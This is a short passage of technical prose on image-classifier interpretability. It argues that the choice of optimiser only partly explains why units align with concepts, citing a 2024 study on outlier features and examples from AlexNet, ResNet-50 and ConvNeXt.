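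For image classifiers, the optimiser is at most part of the explanation. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared gradient descent with Adam on an image classification task where both trained at similar speeds, and again found fewer extreme values with gradient descent. But AlexNet and ResNet-50 are usually trained using gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes, and their units still match more concepts than random directions do. ConvNeXt is usually trained using a variant of Adam, yet its units matched slightly fewer concepts than rotated axes did.
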